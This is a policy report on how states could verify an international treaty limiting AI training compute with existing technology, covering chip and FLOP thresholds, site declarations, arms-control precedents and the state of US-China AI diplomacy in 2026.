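# Verifying an international AI agreement with existing technology

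## What has to be verified, and what counts as existing technology

Verification is how each party to an international agreement finds out whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties rely on declarations, inspectors and satellites for this. No treaty yet limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI), but researchers and advocacy groups have drafted several. Most of the drafts would set a compute limit, an agreed ceiling on chips, sites, electric power, computing speed or the size of training runs. Whether states could check such a limit with existing tools depends on what they must check and how sure they need to be.

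### Why the limit falls on computing power

Modern AI models run on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic used in training and inference. Training is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. The same chips can usually do either. Developers install them by the thousand in data centers, buildings that supply power, cooling and the fast network that lets many chips work on one problem.

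Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a computation, while FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs them. A simple product connects the two:

FLOP of a training run = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a number format common in training, and it is reasonable to assume that a real run achieves 40 percent of that. Ten thousand H100s would then perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives as the approximate training compute of that year's most powerful systems.

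Data and algorithms matter as much as chips, but they are harder to track because an engineer can carry them across a border on a drive or in memory. Chips are physical objects, so an outsider has places to look for them at each stage from factory to power line. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), and nearly all of that power becomes heat, which takes a large cooling plant to remove. Chip production also depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

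An outsider sees a data center's capacity, though, not how it is used. Ten thousand chips could spend a month on a forbidden training run or on serving customers, and the building would look much the same from the road. Wasil and colleagues therefore distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, which may take place inside a known data center. Satellites and trade records mainly help detect unauthorized data centers, while detecting an unauthorized training run requires someone to get inside.

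### Where the line runs

In this report, a tool counts as existing technology if a verifier could use it now, on chips already installed, without a new cryptographic protocol or a new chip feature.

| Tool | What a verifier can learn from it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and seals | Whether the chips in a rack are the declared ones, and whether anyone has opened the rack | Existing |
| Cameras and on-site inspectors | How many chips a site holds, and what enters and leaves | Existing |
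| Electricity meters and utility records | How much power a site draws, and so roughly how many chips it can run | Existing |
| Customs and sales records | Who bought chips and where the shipments went | Existing |
| Satellites | Construction, cooling plant, power connections | Existing |
| Location checks through attestation | Roughly where a responding chip is | Borderline |
| Rerunning part of a declared computation | Whether the declared work gives the declared result | Borderline |
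| Cryptographic proofs of training | That a stated computation took place, without sight of the data | Outside |
| New on-chip limits, licences or kill switches | Little directly; they restrict what the chip can do | Outside |
| Tamper-resistant enclosures with monitoring electronics | What the chips inside are doing | Outside |

Most of the tools marked as existing have already been used in other fields. Wasil and colleagues describe two examples. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programs, uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan its visits. Under the Blue Lantern program, the US State Department checks buyers of American arms before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Tracing a missile component to its buyer closely resembles tracing a crate of AI accelerators, although neither precedent involves a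 data center.

The ten methods that Wasil and colleagues assembled divide fairly well along this line. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these national technical means, somewhat stretching a treaty term for satellites and other intelligence tools to cover informants and bank records. Three more are inspections, which require access to data centers, chip factories and AI developers. Only the last two, chip location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, require agreements about the hardware itself, so eight of the ten are available in principle today.

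That count overstates what existing tools can do. In a note to their diagram, Wasil and colleagues add that data center inspections probably need chips with activity logs to reveal unauthorized training runs. Inspectors can count accelerators, interview staff and read documents, but it is much harder to establish what the accelerators computed last month without some record that the host could not have edited. Limiting verification to existing technology therefore makes it only slightly harder to count chips, but considerably harder to check how they are used.

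Cryptographic proofs would address that problem directly. An article in Lawfare describes how one party can run an agreed program on its private data and hand over the result, while the other party can be certain that the right program ran on the right data without seeing the data. This would appeal to rivals with secrets to protect. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, arguing that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. That is a fair statement about cryptography, but extending such proofs to months of work on tens of thousands of chips, in a form that a hostile government would accept, is still a research problem, so an agreement signed next year could not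 depend on them.

Location checks are harder to classify because part of the hardware is already in place. Recent accelerators, such as the H100, support attestation. The chip holds a secret key from the factory and can sign a message with it, which shows that the message came from that chip. To check location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The method needs new software and a network of trusted servers, but no new chips. A state that holds the chip can try to extract the key, or it can avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. Wasil and colleagues class location tracking as hardware-dependent, and they caution that the real-world effectiveness of some methods in that group is unknown.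 A location check can add to other evidence, but a finding of compliance should not depend on it.

Rerunning a declared computation is borderline for a different reason. It can be done on ordinary computers, but the verifier needs the developer's data, code and intermediate results, plus some assurance that the chips actually ran the declared computation. Some monitoring devices on power and network cables count as existing technology, such as a plain electricity meter. Others do not, such as a device that uses fluctuations in the current to infer whether a cluster is training or serving a model.

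Such a narrow definition of existing technology has a drawback. Koopmanschap and Barten note that reliable checks on chip activity would let permitted work continue and lower the continuing expense of monitoring, which would make an agreement easier to accept. Without such checks, the proposal they follow has inspectors power off any hardware whose use they cannot verify, then monitor it continuously to confirm that it stays off, which meters and cameras can do. The argument for the narrow definition is mostly about time. A control that requires new silicon would cover none of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI, a research institute whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counts worldwide.

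### Three tasks for the verifier

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide verification into three tasks according to where a chip might be. The chip may be in a facility the verifier already monitors, be coming out of a factory, or already exist somewhere the verifier does not know about.

One job of verification is to **ensure that no monitored facility uses its chips to violate the agreement**. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that parties gather their chips into a limited number of facilities, where inspectors have continuing physical access and cameras watch the equipment. They then add layers, such as on-chip mechanisms, that mostly don't count as existing technology. Their confidence rests on crude physical control, since every chip is in a known building and, in the worst case, the operator can cut the power from a single point.

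One aim is for every new chip relevant to the limit to end up in a monitored facility. Inspectors would follow chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Exporters would treat any transfer outside the system as forbidden by default, and any factory that inspectors could not track would stop production. This approach depends on the supply chain being concentrated, and therefore on the cooperation of a few firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands.

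**Finding existing chips that are hidden.** When an agreement begins, most existing chips would come under monitoring because their owners declare them. Inspectors would have to search for the rest, since self-reporting alone cannot reveal chips that owners leave out. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that the reporting duties in current AI laws do not replace external oversight.

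The jobs depend on one another. If tracking of new chips is complete, the hidden stock can't grow, and the verifier has to search thoroughly only once, at the start. If tracking misses some chips, the verifier has to keep searching. Suppose a state declares 900,000 of its million accelerators and hides the rest. Perfect monitoring of the declared chips would show full compliance but provide no evidence about the hidden 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the job most likely to fail as the facilities that matter get smaller. They also find that this job and the tracking of new chips receive less attention in existing proposals than the monitoring of chips already under control.

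The scheme treats each job as a technical matter and does not model how countries such as the United States and China would confirm that each other's domestic enforcement is genuine. This gap matters for a treaty because a rival government would see a chip registry that satisfies a national regulator as only a claim. The scheme also excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

The division grew out of a young literature. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* dealt with verifying large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on it for tracking chips from the factory, rerunning declared workloads and privacy-preserving proofs of training. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues also considered undeclared data centers and methods that need no cooperation. In 2025 Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart compiled a catalogue of as many as a hundred measures, by Koopmanschap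 and Barten's count. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a long study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had contributors from more than twenty institutions, including the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The split into three jobs comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Scher and colleagues put verification at the center of the draft because they expect the parties not to trust one another.

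The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare in their tables rely heavily on familiar tools. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and five include monitoring of power consumption. Cryptographic proofs of training appear in four. Some older techniques are surprisingly rare. Only three proposals include inspections of chip factories, and only two include detection of illegal chip trade.

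### How good the evidence has to be

No verifier will account for every accelerator in the world. Arms controllers faced the same problem from the start and adopted a standard that does not require a complete accounting. An early version appears in a 1946 report on atomic energy, which a board of consultants wrote for Dean Acheson, then US under secretary of state, and which Wasil and colleagues cite. The consultants wanted a system of control that would give reliable danger signals early enough for other nations to act. Arms controllers usually cite the version that Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, gave senators in 1988. He said verification of a missile treaty would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so deny the other side the benefit of it.

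The standard covers how significant a violation is and how quickly it must be detected, and the IAEA has set numbers for both. Its "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For unirradiated plutonium, it aims to detect a diversion of that size within about a month, reasoning that a state could convert the material into a weapon in that time.

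For AI, Wasil and colleagues ask for warning that is early, meaning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and reliable, meaning that detection is very likely. The training-run arithmetic gives some idea of what "early" would demand. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, which is generous to the violator at large scale, 10²⁵ FLOP takes:

- nearly eight years on 100 hidden H100s
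- about 290 days on 1,000
- 29 days on 10,000
- about three days on 100,000

A hundred missing chips would be a minor problem under a limit of that size, but if a hundred thousand were missing, there would be no time to respond once the run had begun. The warning would have to come earlier, while the violator was still collecting the chips or constructing the building, which is slow work and leaves more traces.

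One weakness of the nuclear analogy is that physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI capability. A hidden stock of chips that is harmless when the parties sign may become significant a few years later, even if nobody adds to it. Detection is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what the response to a violation should be.

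### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are a long way from negotiating any of this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists an official AI dialogue between the United States and China among the main results of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's May 2026 summit in Beijing, and names verification among the concerns that could upset such talks. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

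*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) quotes the relevant passages of both governments' summaries. The American summary provides for an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The Chinese summary adds that the countries can jointly prevent misuse and that AI must remain under human control. The article notes that the measures include no enforcement or verification mechanism. It classifies them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

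In November the US and China kept talking about AI but put little in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was not yet working in the middle of the month, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cited Reuters. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips over Chinese objections, so the two countries are already in dispute over hardware that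 a verifier would need to count.

Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The official wording that these outlets quote from September and November does not commit either side to letting the other check anything.

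Domestic law provides little basis for verification. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public, but that the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing place inside a laboratory during development. Zhao added that the American proposal to embed such evaluators was not US regulation either.

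The most direct treatment of verification between the United States and China has come from outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve Chinese and Western authors, was published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. It examines how to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and discusses three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Existing tools are enough for most human oversight but for few of the proofs. Shih and colleagues say that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and they want more research, testing and contact with public authorities before the two countries settle on any arrangement.

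## Write the limit as something that can be counted

An agreement that banned "dangerous AI" would give an inspector nothing to measure. Many drafters would prefer to limit what models can do. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says its own draft treaty avoids such limits because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be too late. The drafts therefore limit computing power, and they have to define the limit as a quantity that an outsider can count, or at least estimate.

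### What an agreement could limit

| Quantity | What an observer would have to see |
|---|---|
| Total chips a party holds | Every accelerator in the country, in racks or in storage, with some assurance that the count is complete |
| Chips at one site | The racks at that site and its network links to other sites |
| Electric power at one site | Meter readings for the grid connection and for any generators on the premises |
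| New construction | Building work, in enough detail to tell a data center from a warehouse |
| Chip production | The output of the plants that fabricate, package and test accelerators |
| FLOP in one training run | Which chips worked on the run, for how long, how fast and in what number format |
| Permitted uses | What the chips computed, such as whether a cluster trained a new model or served an old one |

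Some of these limits are easy to observe but leave obvious gaps. A ban on new construction still lets an operator replace the chips in an existing building with faster ones, and a production cap does not cover chips already in use.

A cap on chips per site needs a definition of a site, since an operator could otherwise put half a cluster on each side of a road and connect the halves with a fast cable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they share a workload over a network. They chose that bandwidth because internet connections outside data centers are slower. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility,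 and three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth.

Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is close enough to 10¹⁵ for most purposes. The unit measures only arithmetic speed. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, point out that a system's training capacity also depends on how fast its chips can fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another. They would leave those measures for secondary checks, because they vary too much to give a clear trigger. The draft treaty, however, also counts a cluster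 if it has more accelerator memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). This rule is meant to stop developers from spreading an illicit run over many small clusters.

Very low caps also cover consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. At that ratio, 16 H100s equal about 48 gaming cards. Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals own that much computing power, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. A gaming café with 48 such cards might still have to declare itself under a strict reading of their definition.

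### From chips to training runs

Limits on hardware and limits on training runs use different units. The formula that converts one into the other is:

**training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

The number of chips includes only those working on the run, which may be fewer than the number in the building. If the run uses several types of chip, the verifier does the calculation for each type separately and adds the results.

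Peak FLOP/s is the speed of a chip with all its arithmetic units busy. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the peak, so an H100 that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers. Lower precision introduces small rounding errors, which developers can often tolerate. A treaty also has to specify whether the peak includes the speedup from "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications and can double the speed a manufacturer advertises. The draft treaty uses the peak without sparsity.

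Utilization is the share of the peak that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and failures interrupt the work. The 40 percent used here is an assumption, and a well-run cluster may do better.

The last factor is the length of the run, at 86,400 seconds a day. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the formula gives these times, rounded:

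| H100s | Approximate power | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
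| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, rather than five. They assume 8-bit numbers, which double the peak, and 50 percent utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. Together, these assumptions make the run 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are valid, but if a treaty relies on the slower one, a violator could finish three years earlier than its drafters expected.

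The choice of number format also creates a loophole. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform twice as many operations under the same cap. Under the draft treaty, the developer reports either the 16-bit equivalent or the number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. For hardware, the draft offers an alternative unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length. An H100 scores about the same in 8-bit and 16-bit formats because its speed doubles when the bit length halves.

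Developers and verifiers can also disagree about which operations count. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The operator may have reported honestly if the agreement doesn't specify whether repeated calculations count.

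The limit also has to define where a training run begins and ends, because a developer could otherwise stop a run just below the cap and call the next stage a new one. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre proposes adding up every computation that affected the finished model, including data preparation and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. If a large model generated training material for a small one, the large model's training counts toward the small model's total. This closes the loophole, but a verifier would need to know about all the computation that went into the model, including work that other companies may have done years earlier.

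### From chips to megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100s works out to one kilowatt per chip, including each chip's share of its server's power. A verifier can use the ratio to estimate the number of chips from the power or the power from the number of chips. A site that draws 1 megawatt probably can't run many more than 1,000 H100s at full speed, and a site with 100,000 of them needs around 100 megawatts, which is a large load for any utility.

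The ratio holds only for the H100, and newer accelerators generally do more arithmetic per watt. Suppose a later chip performs twice as many FLOP/s per watt. Ten megawatts would then power the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, and the site would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks instead of 29 days, with no change on its electricity meter. A power limit therefore allows more computation as operators replace their hardware, unless the parties lower it. To get an upper bound on capacity from a meter reading, a verifier should assume that the operator uses the most efficient chip it could have obtained.

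A limit on the number of chips has the same problem, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this, but the verifier then has to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips.

### The thresholds in four proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found specific thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The four are the draft treaty, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues' plan *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's essay. Aguirre's thresholds appear in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. The H100 figures in brackets are conversions at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

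| Threshold | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training runs above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of a finished model above | none | 10²³ FLOP | none | none |
| Ban on computing speed above | none | none | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |
| Monitoring or licensing of runs above | none | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
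| Monitoring or licensing of computing speed above | none | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The compute thresholds in proposed bans on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. Ten thousand H100s would pass the lowest threshold in three days but take almost eight years to pass the highest. Miotti has proposed both. In *Taking control* (2023), he and Akash Wasil recommended the lowest, a moratorium on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

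Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. MIRI estimates that the near-frontier models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training either one would have broken the ban. It argues that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, and that the limit should leave a margin as better algorithms reduce that amount. It concedes that higher thresholds are easier to monitor, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000, but it gave this advantage little weight. It also says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The treaty's lower threshold for further training covers the 50 to 100 models that, by Scher and colleagues' count, had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of those models openly and can't recall them, but a treaty can still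 forbid large changes to them.

The speed limits apply to different things. Miotti's limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s applies to facilities. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the advocacy group ControlAI, uses the same figure and would require a licence for data centers and cloud providers that operate above it. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to the computation that goes into one AI system's outputs. A data center with 300,000 H100s could meet Aguirre's limit as long as no single system used more than about 100,000 of them at once, so counting the chips in the building would not show whether the operator had complied.

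### Limits on holdings and limits on use

The other limits divide the same way. Caps on chips, sites, power, construction and production restrict what a party has or makes, and an observer can check them by counting or measuring physical things. Caps on training runs and lists of permitted uses restrict what a party does with its chips. Scher and colleagues cite arms control treaties of both kinds as precedents for numerical caps. The START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each underground nuclear test to a yield of 150 kilotons, so a verifier had to estimate the size of each explosion.

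Suppose a treaty allows 10,000 H100s at a site. An inspector who counts 9,800 has checked compliance at that site without needing to know how the chips were used. Suppose instead that the treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, those 9,800 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Counting them can't show whether the operator spent the year on a dozen legal runs, on serving customers, or on one run at twelve times the limit.

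The length of a run also doesn't show whether it stayed under the cap. Ten thousand H100s running for 29 days would perform about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 30 percent utilization, and about 2.5 × 10²⁵ with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent. The first total is under the cap and the second is well over it. To tell which run took place, the verifier needs the code or trustworthy records of the run. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, however, that both the Act and the former US order rely on figures that companies report themselves, which a rival government would have little reason to accept.

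Drafters can avoid part of the problem by turning a limit on computation into a limit on the number of chips a site may hold. They choose the shortest time a forbidden run should take, and use the formula to find the number of chips that would take that long. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP to take at least a year, a site could have about 800 H100s if its operator used 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, but only about 320 with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent. Miotti's two bans fit together in this way, since a cluster at his limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need almost eight years at 40 percent utilization to reach his limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The method fails if operators can link several sites, so the draft treaty also limits bandwidth.

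A limit of 800 H100s per site would also harm legitimate users, because it would close large data centers that only answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore allow large clusters inside monitored facilities and apply the 16-chip limit everywhere else. Inspectors must still find out what the chips in the monitored facilities compute.

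## Collect declarations of chips and data centers

A limit of 800 H100s per site is hard to check until the verifier knows which sites exist and what their operators say they hold. Arms control treaties usually begin by requiring each party to declare this in writing. A baseline declaration is a party's first full statement of its chips and data centers. It is correct if everything it lists is there, and complete if it lists everything it should.

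### What the baseline declaration should contain

In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party registers the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register also gives serial numbers where they exist, and describes the connections between the chips. Inspectors could plan a visit from that, but a verifier who works from a distance also needs data on power and construction. A fuller form would have these fields:

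| Field | What the party states | Where an error could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Coordinates of each building and a plan drawn to scale | Satellite images |
| Owner and operator | Legal names, and the main tenants | Company registers, sales contracts |
| Chips | Number of each model, and the total in H100-equivalents | Shipping records, a count on site |
| Serial numbers | One for each accelerator, listed by server | Manufacturers' records, spot checks |
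| Rack layout | Which servers stand in which rack and room | A walk through the building |
| Network | Type and speed of links inside the site and to other sites | Cables and switches, purchase records |
| Power | Capacity of the grid connection and of any generators | Utility records, fuel deliveries |
| Chips outside racks | Chips in storage, in transit or under repair | Customs records, warehouse visits |
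| Planned construction | Place, capacity and opening date | Building permits, satellite images |

The fields in a declaration can be checked against each other, which makes a false entry harder to sustain. Suppose an operator declares 4,000 H100s in 500 eight-chip servers, which should draw about 4 megawatts. If the site has a 12-megawatt grid connection, the operator has to explain the other 8 megawatts, which might be for ordinary computers, a planned expansion or thousands of undeclared chips.

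Declared coordinates need to be more precise than some older treaties required. START I generally gave coordinates to the nearest minute of arc, according to Federation of American Scientists notes on the treaty, while the earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles used seconds for some facilities. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometers, and several data centers can fit within that distance in a busy industrial district. A second is about 31 meters, which is precise enough to identify one large building. START I also required site diagrams showing boundaries, road and rail entrances, and reference points, so inspectors knew in advance which exits to watch.

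Serial numbers stop a party from counting the same chips twice. Without them, an operator could truck 2,000 accelerators from one site to another between inspections, and both counts would match the declaration. New START gave every long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. The U.S. State Department (2010) explained that the identifier would appear in notifications and that inspectors could check it. A state with a million accelerators would have to list a million serial numbers, but manufacturers and large operators probably have most of that data already.

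Chips in storage are easy to leave out of a declaration because they draw no power. An operator could also hide working chips by reporting them as defective, so Scher and colleagues count a defective chip as functional until the treaty's technical body has certified its destruction.

### How soon the updates must follow

| Agreement | First declaration | Full update | Notice of particular events | Status in December 2026 |
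|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Before signature | Every six months | Within five days of most changes in the data | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | Within 45 days of entry into force | Every six months | 48 hours before a new solid-fueled missile left Russia's Votkinsk factory | Expired in February 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Within 30 days of entry into force for each party | Every year | Varies with the activity | In force |
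| Draft AI treaty | Within 120 days of entry into force | Every 90 days | 14 days before any transfer of chips | Proposal |

Besides quarterly updates, the verifier needs a notice whenever a substantial number of chips moves, a site gains power capacity or a new building opens. Without these notices, a party could move 10,000 H100s into a building, finish a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and move the chips out again between two truthful updates. The draft treaty goes further by requiring the technical body to approve each transfer and allowing inspectors to watch it.

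Applying that rule to every replacement chip would create too much paperwork. If 5 percent of the accelerators at a 100,000-chip site failed each year, the operator would replace about 14 a day. A workable agreement might let operators log small replacements and report them monthly, while still requiring advance notice of larger shipments.

### What the older treaties collected

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged a database before they signed START I. It covered the number, location and types of missiles, launchers and bombers, along with related facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. They reported later changes on standard forms, which are numbered up to 153 in the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol*.

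The U.S. State Department's 2012 slides, *The New START Treaty*, list 43 types of notification for events such as missile movements, flight tests and new types of weapon. The U.S. Defense Department's published form for reporting changes would need little rewriting for AI chips. It asks for the type of item, the site and its coordinates, the unique identifiers, the change in number, the new total and the date.

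The two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications by April 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. That is almost six a day over eleven years. The exchange continued after the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and after Russia invaded Ukraine. It ended in 2023, when Russia announced it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not respond to a Russian offer to observe the main limits for another year. In October the Kremlin was still calling for talks on a replacement, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*.

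The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry as well as governments, which makes it closer to the AI case in one respect. Article III requires each new party to give the precise location and a detailed inventory of any chemical weapons it owns, and to declare every production facility it has had since the start of 1946, including closed ones. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities, most of which the owners have verifiably destroyed. An AI agreement could likewise ask parties to list chips they have already exported, lost or scrapped. A verifier would need those figures to test whether a declaration is complete by comparing it with chip production and trade.

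### Why a false declaration is still useful

A party that intends to cheat will presumably file a false declaration. The filing still helps, because it commits the party to specific figures for specific sites. Suppose satellite images show a new hall with cooling equipment for 10 megawatts. Without declarations, this is one suspicious building among many, and the host can explain it however it likes. If the host has declared that it has no data center in that district, the verifier can ask whether this building is one, and a utility record or a visit could answer that.

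New START used the same principle for warheads. Before an inspection, the host declared how many reentry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, were on each deployed missile at the base. Inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The host could not know which missile they would choose, so any false number risked exposure. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) argues that this risk can deter false declarations.

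After the data stopped, the United States still had its satellites, and the same report concludes with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was probably close to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and the State Department could not rule out that it had exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspections and data updates would have reduced this uncertainty without removing it, according to the State Department. Satellites would probably leave similar uncertainty about AI chips, since a hall with 10,000 accelerators looks much like a hall with 11,000.

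Declarations can also give false assurance. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that an early IAEA system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities because it was designed around the sites that states declared. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system afterwards.

### What governments already collect

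Some of the necessary data already reaches governments, though for other purposes.

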